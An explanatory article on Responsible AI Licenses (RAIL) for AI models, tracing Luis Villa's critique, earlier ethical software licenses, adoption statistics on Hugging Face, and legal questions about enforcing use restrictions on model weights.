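# Luis Villa on RAIL licenses and use restrictions in AI model licensing

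## What are RAIL licenses, and who is Luis Villa?

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL licenses, are standard legal texts that let people use an AI model, or the code around it, except for listed harmful purposes. They became widely known in 2022, when the makers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion each released their model under one. That autumn Luis Villa, a lawyer who has spent most of his career on open-source software, published a close reading of the licenses. He shared the drafters' aims but doubted that copyright was a good tool for achieving them, though he still expected the licenses to matter a good deal. Both the licenses and his doubts are based on how open-source licensing works.

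### How a public license works

By default, copyright law forbids anyone but the owner to copy, change or distribute a program. A license gives others permission to do these things, usually on conditions. In ordinary business, two parties negotiate the license. A public license is a standard text, placed in a file beside the code, that grants permissions to everyone who receives the work and keeps to the conditions, with no negotiation or signature.

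The conditions vary a lot. The MIT License, one of the shortest, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and including a copy of the license. The GNU General Public License (GPL) uses copyleft, which means that anyone who distributes a modified version must share it under the same terms. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, describes the GPL as a social trade in which developers give back to the community for what they receive from it.

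For years nobody was sure how American courts would treat such licenses. Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, complained that no court had properly tested a license that passes from person to person without a signature. An important ruling came in 2008, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. The plaintiff had published code under the Artistic License, a public license, and the defendant used it in commercial software without following the terms. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, the trial court thought the license was so broad that breaking its terms could not be copyright infringement. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit threw out that ruling.

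The case depended on whether the license's terms were conditions or covenants, as the law firm Proskauer explained in *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008). A condition limits the permission, so someone who breaks it is copying without a license, and the owner can sue for infringement. A covenant is only a promise, so breaking it is a breach of contract. The appeals court found that the terms were conditions, partly because the Artistic License granted its rights "provided that" the user met certain terms. California contract law treats that phrase as conditional, the legal blog Filewrapper reported. The judges also accepted that a public licensor has interests other than money. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2008) listed some of these, including telling later users who wrote the original and making sure that the license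 stays with the work.

### What open source rules out

Attribution and copyleft govern what people do when they copy and distribute a program. But both the free-software and open-source movements have a firm rule against restricting what people do when they run it.

The free-software movement calls this rule freedom zero. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines it as the freedom "to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". Any person or organization may use the program for any kind of job without telling the developer. Copyleft is compatible with freedom zero because it only stops people who redistribute a program from taking software freedoms away from others, but use restrictions conflict with it. Richard Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, compares such restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write.

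The open-source movement wrote its version into the Open Source Definition, the criteria by which the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, decides whether a license counts as open source. Two of the ten points matter for RAIL. Under point 5, a license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Under point 6, it may not keep anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavor. The OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives business and genetic research as examples of such fields. The drafters mainly wanted point 6 to stop licenses that looked open but kept companies out.

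Perens gives the example of an electronic design program that the University of California at Berkeley once released under a license forbidding the South African police to use it. The license failed point 5 because it singled out a group. A ban on police work in general would have failed point 6 instead. Perens thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but the license did not change when apartheid ended, and people who had built on the program still had to put the same ban on their own versions.

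### Where the RAIL licenses came from

RAIL's founders knew these rules and decided to break with them. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposal to 2018, and the RAIL Initiative's timeline dates the first prototype licenses to January 2019. The founders, who included researchers at Google, Microsoft and IBM, had met in the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. Christopher Hines, a patent lawyer, talked with them for most of a year before drafting the first two licenses, an end-user license for finished software and a license for source code.

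VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* gives examples of the misuse they had in mind. An insurer that used a fitness-tracking app to raise its customers' premiums might violate a RAIL license, as might someone who turned a camera filter into a tool for deceptive deepfakes. Danish Contractor, a co-founder then at IBM Research in New Delhi, said that ethical guidelines were promises with no real means of enforcement and that a license might be better grounded. Hines expected several legal challenges.

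*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) later set out the theory behind RAIL licenses. It describes a developer who wants to share a model but worries about misuse. The developer could withhold the model, as OpenAI did when it first published only a much smaller version of its text generator GPT-2. A license with use restrictions, which the paper calls behavioral use clauses, is meant as a less drastic option. Someone who broke such a clause could face claims for breach of contract, infringement, or both.

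The paper also shows where the clauses might come from. Some of its samples turn ethical principles into contract language, such as a ban on using the technology to spread lies or propaganda, which is taken from the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI. Others are based on the limits of a particular system. IBM's documentation for a weather model said it was trained on data from the northeastern United States and predicted very poorly elsewhere, so the authors wrote a clause forbidding forecasts for anywhere else. They warn against vague wording because most users can convince themselves that they are not engaged in evil. Their example is the license of JSON, a common data format, which is otherwise permissive but says the software is "for Good, not Evil".

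None of this had much to do with large models until BigScience, an open research collaboration, finished BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. The BLOOM license is dated 19 May 2022 (BigScience, 2022). Its restrictions covered the model and its derivatives but not the source code, because the code was already available on standard open-source terms. For the restrictions, the drafters drew on BLOOM's model card (a standard document on a model's purpose, performance and limits), the views of participants from several disciplines and, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported, the EU's proposed AI Act.

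People kept asking whether BLOOM was open. It was free to use and redistribute, but the word "RAIL" didn't indicate this, and Meta had meanwhile released the models OPT-175 and SEER under licenses that also restricted use but allowed only research use. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* gives this confusion as the reason for the naming scheme the initiative published in August 2022.

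The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL license as one that restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same restrictions. Letters after the name show what the restrictions apply to: D for data, A for an application or service, M for a model, and S for source code. Multiple letters appear in that order, so a license for a model and its source code would be a RAIL-MS. The prefix "Open" means that the license charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the work and its derivatives as they choose, as long as they keep the use restrictions. Meta's research-only terms could therefore be RAIL but not OpenRAIL. "Open" here does not mean open source, as the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* states in capital letters.

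BLOOM's license mentioned BLOOM throughout, which made it awkward for anyone else to use. On 18 August 2022, BigScience (2022) therefore issued the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a general license for any machine-learning model. Stable Diffusion came out four days later under a related license, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. BigScience has described the CreativeML license both as an adaptation of the BLOOM license and as an update of the general license. Those two licenses contain the same thirteen restrictions in nearly the same words, so it hardly matters which description is right. CreativeML dropped two of the thirteen, the duty to disclose that content is machine-generated and the ban on impersonating people without their consent. Tens of thousands of model repositories later adopted licenses from this family.

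### Inside an OpenRAIL-M license

The BigScience OpenRAIL-M is five pages long, and much of it resembles an open-source license. Its definitions, which follow a preamble, are broader than one might expect. The "Model" is the trained weights and parameters. "Derivatives of the Model" include modified versions, but also any other model trained on the first one's outputs to make it perform similarly, a technique known as distillation. "Distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service, so a company that only sells access over the internet is still distributing it. The accompanying code is defined separately as "Complementary Material", and the use restrictions do not apply to it.

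Each contributor to the model grants the recipient a perpetual, worldwide, free-of-charge and irrevocable copyright license to reproduce, build on, sublicense and distribute it. Contributors also grant a patent license, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the model. In his 2022 essay, now on the software company Sonar's site, Villa traced this structure to the Apache License, a widely used open-source license. He noted that the RAIL license for source code also borrows from Apache but omits the patent grant. The copyright license presupposes that copyright covers the model's weights, which is uncertain.

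The license then sets conditions on distribution, using the phrase from *Jacobsen*. Recipients may host, copy and distribute the model "provided that" they meet four requirements. Three are routine. Distributors must supply a copy of the license, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. The other is to pass on the use restrictions, which "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs the model or a derivative. The distributor must also notify later users of these restrictions. A separate paragraph requires everyone to hold their own users to the same rules.

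The initiative's FAQ gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to run a commercial chatbot. The fine-tuned model is a derivative. The company may sell it under its own commercial license without publishing anything, but that license must include the use restrictions, which also bind the chatbot's users. The FAQ compares this to copyleft, which it only partly resembles. OpenRAIL-M requires only the restrictions to carry over and lets every other term change, whereas the GPL requires the whole license to carry over, including the freedom to share the program.

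The prohibitions are listed in an appendix, Attachment A. The first bans any use that breaks an applicable law. Several cover plain misconduct, such as using the model "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to exploit minors. Others would also restrict respectable institutions. Users may not use the model "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", to make fully automated decisions that adversely affect someone's legal rights, or to generate information for use in law enforcement or asylum processes, for instance by predicting who will commit fraud. Someone who thinks a forbidden use would be harmless in their case can ask the licensor for permission, but freedom zero was meant to make such contact with the developer unnecessary.

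Because the list sits in an appendix, a project can replace it without changing the rest of the license. Villa therefore concluded that it is more accurate to refer to particular versions, such as BigScience's or CreativeML's, than to "the RAIL-M license".

The rest of the license is mostly the usual disclaimer of warranty and liability, plus a paragraph on output, in which the licensor claims no rights but holds the user accountable for it. Paragraph 7, which is less usual, reserves the licensor's right to restrict any use that violates the license, remotely if necessary, and to update the model electronically. It also requires the user to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigScience intended the paragraph for critical model failures. Some users thought they would have to bear the cost of every update, even one that made the model worse, and a later variant, OpenRAIL++-M,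 omitted the duty to run the latest version.

### Luis Villa

Villa had experience writing licenses before he wrote about RAIL. He began in software, doing quality assurance at the Linux company Ximian and tracking bugs for GNOME, a free desktop system, before he became a lawyer. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, he led the revision that produced version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License, and in private practice he worked for Google in its lawsuit with Oracle. He was later deputy general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. His profile on Opensource.com, *Luis Villa*, also says he served on the OSI's board and chaired its licensing committee, so he had experience applying the Open Source Definition. When he wrote about RAIL, he was general counsel of Tidelift, a company he had co-founded to support maintainers of open-source software. He was also writing openml.fyi,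 a newsletter on the overlap between open software, open data and machine learning. Sonar has since bought Tidelift, and his own site, lu.is, lists him as Sonar's VP Legal for Product and Policy. He also sits on the board of Creative Commons, whose licenses do for texts and images roughly what open-source licenses do for code.

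## What did earlier ethical licenses teach Villa, and did his test predict RAIL's spread?

For almost three years before his RAIL essay, Villa had been writing about ethical licenses, which forbid uses of software that their authors consider wrong. Several appeared in 2019. In March, Chinese developers published the 996.icu license to protest "996" schedules, which run from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a licensee must obey all applicable labor law and may not force employees to give up their remedies under that law. About a quarter of a million people starred the project on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, making it the site's second-most-starred project.

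Villa left open whether 996.icu was effective or even a good idea. He was struck by how many programmers backed it, and by leaders who said free and open-source software had inspired them. The established open-source organizations gave them tepid support at best, which he called "a squandered opportunity to build bridges". He also thought these organizations had done little in twenty years to explain why software should remain open to everyone, including people who do harm with it.

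In *Ethical source-available licenses challenge open source*, a guest post for Computer Weekly, Villa reported a near-consensus among open-source lawyers that licensing is at best a poor tool for promoting ethical beliefs. It is hard to write a clause that closes every loophole without also catching innocent companies. Licensees, especially those who already behave badly, also tend to ignore a license unless someone has the money and people to enforce it. Villa added that lawyers had voiced similar worries about the GPL, and he expected some ethical licenses to gain a foothold anyway.

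### Villa reads the Hippocratic License

Apart from 996.icu, the earlier ethical license Villa took most seriously was the Hippocratic License, which barred uses that knowingly harm people. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer known for a widely used code of conduct for software projects, published it in September 2019. Perens's *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The "Hippocratic License" Can't Work* applauded the sentiment but called the license simplistic and self-contradictory, and pointed out that it broke the Open Source Definition. Boing Boing (2019) reported that Ehmke told critics the definition was "horribly dated" because it gave developers no way to keep their technology from fascists.

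In early 2020 the maintainers of vcr, a Ruby library that records a program's web requests so that tests can replay them, moved it from the MIT License to the Hippocratic License. More than 15,000 repositories depended on vcr, and Villa's own company, Tidelift, used it too. In *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use*, which Sonar now hosts, Villa explained how companies would respond.

He thought most companies would never notice the new license and would keep using vcr, possibly infringing its copyright. More careful companies would check the license against a list of approved ones, fail to find it, and stay on version 5.0.0, the last under MIT, hoping the maintainers would relent or someone would write a replacement. Very few would ask a lawyer to read the text, and the lawyer would start by looking for a flaw serious enough to reject it outright.

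Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, went through the first two responses in turn. The changelog from Debian (2021) shows that its maintainers uploaded vcr 6.0.0, which carried the Hippocratic License, in December 2020 and went back to 5.0.0 the following March because of the license. One Debian developer had expected to remove the library and switch off tests in the packages that relied on it. Another tried the old version with a few patches and found that those packages still passed their tests, so avoiding the license took Debian little work. Other users kept downloading the new releases. RubyGems' *vcr 6.3.1* (2024) lists that release under both Hippocratic 2.1 and MIT and counts 14.8 million downloads of it, few of which can have involved a lawyer.

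A lawyer who did read the license would have found a serious flaw in version 1.3, which prohibited harm to the "economic well-being" of others. A successful business usually leaves a rival worse off. In version 1.2, which the license catalog AboutCode preserves, the clause covered only harm that violated the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A court might have read that limit as sparing ordinary competition, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that reading.

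Version 2.0, the first that attorneys helped to draft, removed the phrase. Villa thought it still raised four hard questions for a company.

The first was about disproportionate penalties. Version 2.0 required users to comply with laws that protect labor, privacy and similar rights. Companies would readily agree to that, but a breach of labor law would then also breach a copyright license, and the software's owner could act on it. Villa imagined the Linux kernel under these terms. If a company that sells online software inadvertently broke a minor labor rule, it would normally pay a fine. Under the license, it could lose the right to run Linux, which might put it out of business.

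His second question was who decides that a violation has happened. The licensor could end the license over any alleged violation of human-rights principles without proof, even if the licensor had made the allegation up. Villa warned that this could happen "without much warning", which was a little unfair, because the license gave users 90 days to answer an allegation and 90 more to stop using the software. But the same clause left the procedure to the licensor's discretion. In his clause-by-clause review, *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*, Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who had co-written another license with Villa, wasn't sure that the waiting periods bound anyone.

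Villa also asked what would happen if a court found the license invalid. With most open-source licenses, nobody could then use the work, so a company that has broken the terms gains nothing by challenging them. Version 2.0 had a standard clause that keeps the rest of the license in force when a court strikes out one part. A violator could therefore hope to have the human-rights terms struck out and keep using the software. Villa expected the drafters to revise this.

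The last question was who controlled new versions of the license, since licensees could choose to follow any later version posted on its website. Companies could ignore versions they disliked, so Villa saw this mainly as a problem for developers, and he thought they should push for shared control of the site. Mitchell asked what a developer could do if version 3.0 allowed uses they found reprehensible.

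Villa thought a vague ethical license could be harder for a conscientious nonprofit that agrees with it than for a company that tolerates risk. The company will use any ambiguity in its favor, while the nonprofit will try to respect the spirit of the text. The nonprofit may also have obligations to funders or existing communities that conflict with the license, and its lawyers are probably short of time and unfamiliar with human-rights declarations.

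Villa sympathized with the license's goals but asked his team to stay on the MIT version of vcr "for now". He was optimistic about later versions because Ehmke had found lawyers to work for free and was releasing drafts early and often, as software developers do.

### How the drafters responded

The drafters soon dealt with three of his four questions. Under the text in AboutCode's *Hippocratic License v2.1*, an arbitrator settles disputes over human-rights principles, and a licensee who refuses arbitration loses the license. If a court strikes out the human-rights terms, the licensee loses all rights in the software, so licensees now have little reason to challenge those terms. The drafters also removed the option to follow later versions. But a company that breaks a labor or privacy law in using the software still infringes copyright.

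Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License followed in October 2021. Sameeul Haque, a lawyer at the nonprofit Corporate Accountability Lab, wrote it with Ehmke's Organization for Ethical Source. In Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021), he answered the objection that ethics is too subjective for a license. He argued that software developers can write down rules, just as lawyers have written rules of professional conduct and even homeowners' associations regulate loud music at night. He conceded that only litigation could settle whether the license is enforceable. The Organization for Ethical Source acknowledges that the license fails the Open Source Definition and says this is by design.

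The new version spells out its standards, as Mitchell had asked, instead of referring readers to UN declarations. The text in AboutCode's *Hippocratic License v3.0* forbids forced labor, torture, discrimination and interference with union organizing, among other things, and requires equal pay for equal work. Developers can add modules, such as a ban on military organizations or a requirement that workers hold 30% of the seats on a company's board. People harmed by a violation anywhere in a licensee's supply chain may sue the licensee, even if it was not directly responsible.

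A company lawyer would probably like version 3.0 less than 2.1. A licensee has 30 days to remedy a violation after being notified, which makes small breaches less of a problem, but a court finding against the company ends the license immediately. An employer that lost a discrimination case could therefore also lose its license to the software, much as Villa had feared. Version 3.0 also drops the arbitration clause, leaving it unclear who decides whether a violation has occurred. The right to sue makes a company answerable for suppliers it may know little about.

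Few projects use any version of the Hippocratic License. *Hippocratic License 2.1*, a page on the package index Libraries.io, lists 195 packages under that version, including vcr and react-leaflet, a popular tool for putting maps on web pages.

### What makes a license succeed

In early 2020 Villa gave a talk in Brussels on why some licenses catch on, which he turned into a 2021 essay, *So you want to write a successful license*. He argued that a public license is like a product, in that its drafters have to find users, win over doubters and keep revising it for years. He doubted that any new license could still transform the whole industry, as the GPL had, but thought one might make a difference at the margins.

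His most surprising claim was that drafting "almost certainly doesn't matter" above a minimum level of competence. Lawyers thought version 2 of the GPL was badly written and possibly unenforceable, but it was hugely successful. Version 3 and the Mozilla Public License 2.0, which Villa had led the work on, were much better written but spread more slowly. These are only a few cases, though, and version 2 of the GPL appeared when the software industry was far smaller and had fewer established licenses, so it's hard to separate the effect of drafting from that of timing.

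Villa thought a license's adoption depended mostly on things outside its text. Lawyers can veto a license inside companies, so its sponsors must keep explaining it to them, as the Free Software Foundation did with a 22,000-word FAQ about the GPL. Developers need a vision that makes them willing to take some risk. Influential partners help, as IBM did when it invested in Linux, and users want to know who will decide on future versions. Above all, a license probably needs an "unavoidable" application, a program so useful that lawyers have to deal with its license. Linux and the database MySQL did this for the GPL. Villa's counterexample was OpenStreetMap, a huge collaborative map that made many lawyers read the Open Database License, which few other projects adopted.

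He also wanted license drafters to decide whom they would enforce a license against. If a license depended on whether a user had $10,000 invested in oil companies, Villa wouldn't have known how to answer, because his retirement savings were largely in mutual funds, and his answer would hardly have affected carbon emissions. If it instead barred the 100 companies with the largest carbon reserves, almost no one else would have to worry, and its sponsors would have a short list of cautious, well-lawyered targets. Hippocratic 3.0 has an optional module of roughly this kind. It bars companies on the Carbon Underground 200, a published list of owners of fossil-fuel reserves, but it is less tidy than Villa's version because it also bars their affiliates, agents and attorneys.

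### The forecast for RAIL

In his 2022 essay on Sonar's site, Villa applied five of these criteria to RAIL. RAIL covered two potentially unavoidable applications, Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, while no earlier ethical license had covered any. AI practitioners were asking for use restrictions, whereas leaders and funders in open source usually opposed them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had become a partner and included the licenses in the menu it offered developers. Villa saw a promising start on documentation and governance but thought it was too early to judge them. He concluded that RAIL could spread very widely however well or badly it was drafted, and that it might be "the most important license of the next 3-5 years", a period that ends between autumn 2025 and autumn 2027.

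The early numbers supported Villa's prediction. In February 2023, Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* identified RAIL as a new class of license, and that April, Responsible AI Licenses' *Adoption of RAIL Licenses* counted over 8,000 repositories. The table shows counts of Hugging Face repositories by McDuff and colleagues (2024). Its last row comes from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

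| Date | Repositories | Share of licensed repositories | Licenses counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% | RAIL family |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% | RAIL family |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% | RAIL family |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% | RAIL family and company licenses with use restrictions |

In January 2024, RAIL licenses ranked second by number of repositories, after the Apache License, but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. The repository count overstates how many developers chose RAIL on its merits. Anyone who publishes an adapted version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its use restrictions, so one popular model can lead to thousands of RAIL repositories. Text-to-image models were the most common kind under these licenses.

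The 2025 study covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. It counted any license with use restrictions as "RAIL", including those that Meta and Google wrote for their Llama and Gemma models. Other researchers separate these. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), for example, puts the Llama and Gemma licenses in their own category because they also restrict redistribution and commercial use. The drop in RAIL's share is larger under the broader definition. With the 3,566 Llama 2 repositories included, the share was 26% in January 2024, more than twice the 12.1% in 2025. The 2025 share for RAIL proper cannot have been higher than 12.1%. The number of repositories kept growing, but open-source licenses grew much faster and reached 61.5%.

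Some developers chose use restrictions deliberately. The RAIL Initiative put a license generator online in March 2024, and McDuff and colleagues (2025) found that people had made 308 licenses with it by May 2025. The most popular type allowed only research use, so it wasn't an OpenRAIL license.

The most popular models also tend to have open-source licenses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found that 61.4% had permissive licenses, mostly Apache or MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with use restrictions, a group that combines RAIL with the licenses for Llama and some DeepSeek models. Gemma models, which had a separate use policy, made up 3.4%.

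Several leading developers have moved away from use restrictions, or never had them. McDuff and colleagues (2025) noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, restricted uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT License. They also found that Stable Diffusion had switched to an open-source license and back, and they attributed such changes to uncertainty about terms that no court had tested. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a list of licenses that look open but aren't, wrote in July 2025 that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs, with Alibaba's Qwen models under Apache and Z.ai's under MIT. The unusual terms that Willison (2026) has recorded since then mostly protect revenue. The license for Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026, requires businesses that sell access to models to negotiate a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in more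 than $20 million a year. The license for Mistral's Devstral 2 grants no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Some developers still restrict use, but in documents separate from the license. The weights of Apertus 1.5, an open model from October 2026, are under Apache, but anyone who downloads them from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable-use policy (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, though Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it. They argue that Apache's broad permissions leave no legal room for such policies, so these may bind users less firmly than a RAIL license would.

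Villa's criteria predicted the first sixteen months well, but not what came after. Stable Diffusion was as unavoidable as he thought, and its adoption spread RAIL to tens of thousands of repositories. But his essay did not consider what would happen if equally good models arrived under simpler terms. Willison remarked in April 2025 that competition from such models had made Llama's license a liability for Meta, and RAIL faced the same competition. Education also seems to have lagged. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, sorted license discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub. Questions about what a license meant or allowed made up 21.1% of the discussions about language models, against 3.6% for ordinary open-source software. Half of the language-model discussions were still unresolved after two years.

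If importance means influence on other licenses, the forecast looks better. McDuff and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of use restrictions across licenses and found similar bans on harassment and defamation in BigScience's OpenRAIL-M and the terms for Llama and Gemma. The overlap alone doesn't show whether Meta and Google took these bans from RAIL or all three organizations drew on the same existing terms of service.

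## Can a RAIL license be enforced, and against whom?

Anyone who wants to enforce a RAIL license's ban on harassment has to overcome several legal and practical obstacles, no matter how many developers copy the ban. Villa raised most of these obstacles in 2022, and other lawyers and RAIL's drafters have since answered or extended his arguments.

### Does anyone own the weights?

In his essay on Sonar's site, Villa wrote that if someone accused him of violating a RAIL license on a model, his first defense would probably be that he didn't need a license. People make some creative choices when they set up a model's training, but the result is a huge array of numbers that no human can understand. He thought these numbers were closer to data than to creative expression, so copyright might not protect them.

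In *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*, the transcript of an Open Source Initiative (OSI) panel that October, Pamela Chestek, a copyright lawyer on the OSI's board, also doubted that copyright covers a model's parameters, but said that nobody would know until courts took up the question. Danish Contractor, the chair of the RAIL Initiative, said on the same panel that researchers had assumed it did. They were already putting Apache and Creative Commons licenses on models and datasets, so a ruling against copyright would affect many licenses besides RAIL. RAIL would suffer more than Apache, which permits almost everything and leaves its licensors little to enforce, because a RAIL licensor would lose the main legal basis for the use restrictions.

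Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights probably have no copyright under American law. Copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the same comparison could apply to training, because people choose the data and methods but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

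Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of training data, because the United States has no separate right in databases and gathering everything available on the internet takes too little creativity to qualify. Copyright probably does cover the software that runs a model, but users can usually switch to other software. That copyright would be little help to an OpenRAIL-M licensor anyway, because the use restrictions don't cover the code.

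According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the Copyright Office declared in 2025, without case law to support it, that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy. That matters to writers and artists who say a model infringes their copyright, but it doesn't settle whether copyright protects the weights themselves. Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent on that question, though they too thought protection unlikely. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no agreement on whether standard open-source licensing can govern weights.

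### Contract law as a fallback

A licensor without a copyright could still claim that the user broke a contract. Most American courts hold people to online terms if the website gives reasonable notice of them, and Henderson and Lemley note that anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official source has to click to accept the license. But unlike copyright, which can be asserted against strangers, a contract generally binds only those who made it. People often re-upload models with the license altered or missing, and someone who gets a copy that way may not have agreed to any terms.

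Federal law may also override the contract. The Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, but courts disagree about how far this rule reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow that ruling. But in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, so it relied on its terms of service. The court held that the claim was about control over copying, which federal law already covers.

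A ban on harassment resembles copyright less than a ban on copying lyrics does. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may enforce some narrow responsible-use terms as contracts, but they expect bans on training a competing model to be harder to enforce. Villa was wary of attempts to work around missing copyright. Some data licenses had tried, but he thought they were "arguably more binding in spirit" than in law.

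### Escaping by retraining

Even a valid license on one model may not apply to the model that replaces it. When many people write a copyleft program together, each of them owns a part, so changing the license is very hard. Mozilla took years to do it, and the consensus is that the Linux kernel never could. Villa thought this protected small contributors, because large ones couldn't rewrite the code from scratch and had to respect the same terms. But a company with a model's training code and enough money can train a new version that the old license doesn't cover.

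While Villa was writing, an executive at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, seemed to discuss releasing version 1.5 without mentioning the licenses on earlier versions. The spat was small, but it illustrated why Villa found it hard to trust such a company as an equal partner.

OpenRAIL-M tries to extend its restrictions to models distilled from the licensed model's outputs. But Henderson and Lemley point out that contract terms don't attach to outputs that a user posts online, and a company that collects them there may never have accepted the license. A company could also avoid the license by training its own model from the original data. In 2022 the cost of training was a serious deterrent, but by 2026 a company could often avoid that cost by choosing one of the many popular models with no use restrictions.

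### Are the prohibited uses too vague?

Villa also thought the list of prohibited uses was far too short for what it attempted. Criminal and product liability laws typically run to hundreds of pages, and thousands of pages of court decisions interpret them. In his November 2022 slides, *Open(ish) ML*, he described RAIL as an attempt to fit all of criminal law, tort law and human rights law onto a single page.

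Villa expected the use restrictions to be both too broad and too narrow. The BigScience license bans medical advice even from a certified system that a doctor supervises. Stable Diffusion's license bans spreading false information "with the purpose of harming others", which might not cover someone who invents health news just to attract clicks. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) lists a newer medical clause from the RAIL license generator. It allows medical advice from a system with the necessary accreditation, and makes exceptions for supervised research and for use under qualified medical oversight. The newer clause is fairer to hospitals but gives a court more to interpret.

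Kate Downing, a lawyer who writes about open-source licensing, argued in July 2023 that vagueness would probably make some RAIL restrictions unenforceable. She also raised copyright misuse, a doctrine that stops owners from using a copyright to control things it doesn't cover. For the rest of her essay, though, she assumed the restrictions were enforceable.

In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, Mitchell (2023) replied that contract law has no rule against vagueness. Courts may refuse to enforce a vague criminal law, because it applies to people whether or not they agree to it. When a contract is unclear, courts interpret it using dictionaries, evidence of context and, rarely, a rule that reads unclear terms against the side that drafted them. A court can void a contract for "indefiniteness" if an important term is so unclear that the parties may never have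 reached a deal, but this voids the whole license and leaves the user with no permission. That is a real risk only if copyright covers the weights, because otherwise the user doesn't need permission.

Mitchell also pointed to IBM, which repeatedly asked JSON's author for waivers from his "Good, not Evil" rule when it could have ignored the rule as meaningless. Large companies generally follow vague terms or avoid the licensed work. This is good evidence that vague restrictions influence people, though it doesn't show how a court would rule. It also means the restrictions put off harmless users. Mitchell acknowledged this, comparing broad terms to weapons with "splash damage".

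### Who may enforce the restrictions?

Mitchell and Downing agreed that the license lacked some of the terms needed to enforce it. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) imagined that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. The license requires the company to pass on the restrictions as enforceable terms, but doesn't specify who may enforce them. Mitchell couldn't tell whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

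He compared this to a lawsuit that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, had brought against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy had bought Vizio televisions and wanted the source code that the GPL required Vizio to share. The Conservancy hadn't written the code, so one way to frame the case was to ask whether it was an intended third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties intended that person to benefit. A harassment victim would need a similar argument to enforce OpenRAIL-M.

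Villa thought it was reasonable to require developers to pass the terms on to users, but tricky to draft, because developers build many kinds of interfaces for people under many different legal systems. The RAIL team had published model language for this, which he hadn't yet reviewed. Under the license, developers must require their users "to comply" with the restrictions. Mitchell wanted it to add that users must agree to them, since agreement creates a contract. He also couldn't tell whether developers had to sue violators or could just reprimand them.

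### A hospital and a harasser

Villa argued that licenses work best against large organizations with lawyers. Such organizations may look for loopholes, but they at least want to appear compliant. He said the medical restriction would probably influence hospitals, whereas serial harassers don't read license agreements.

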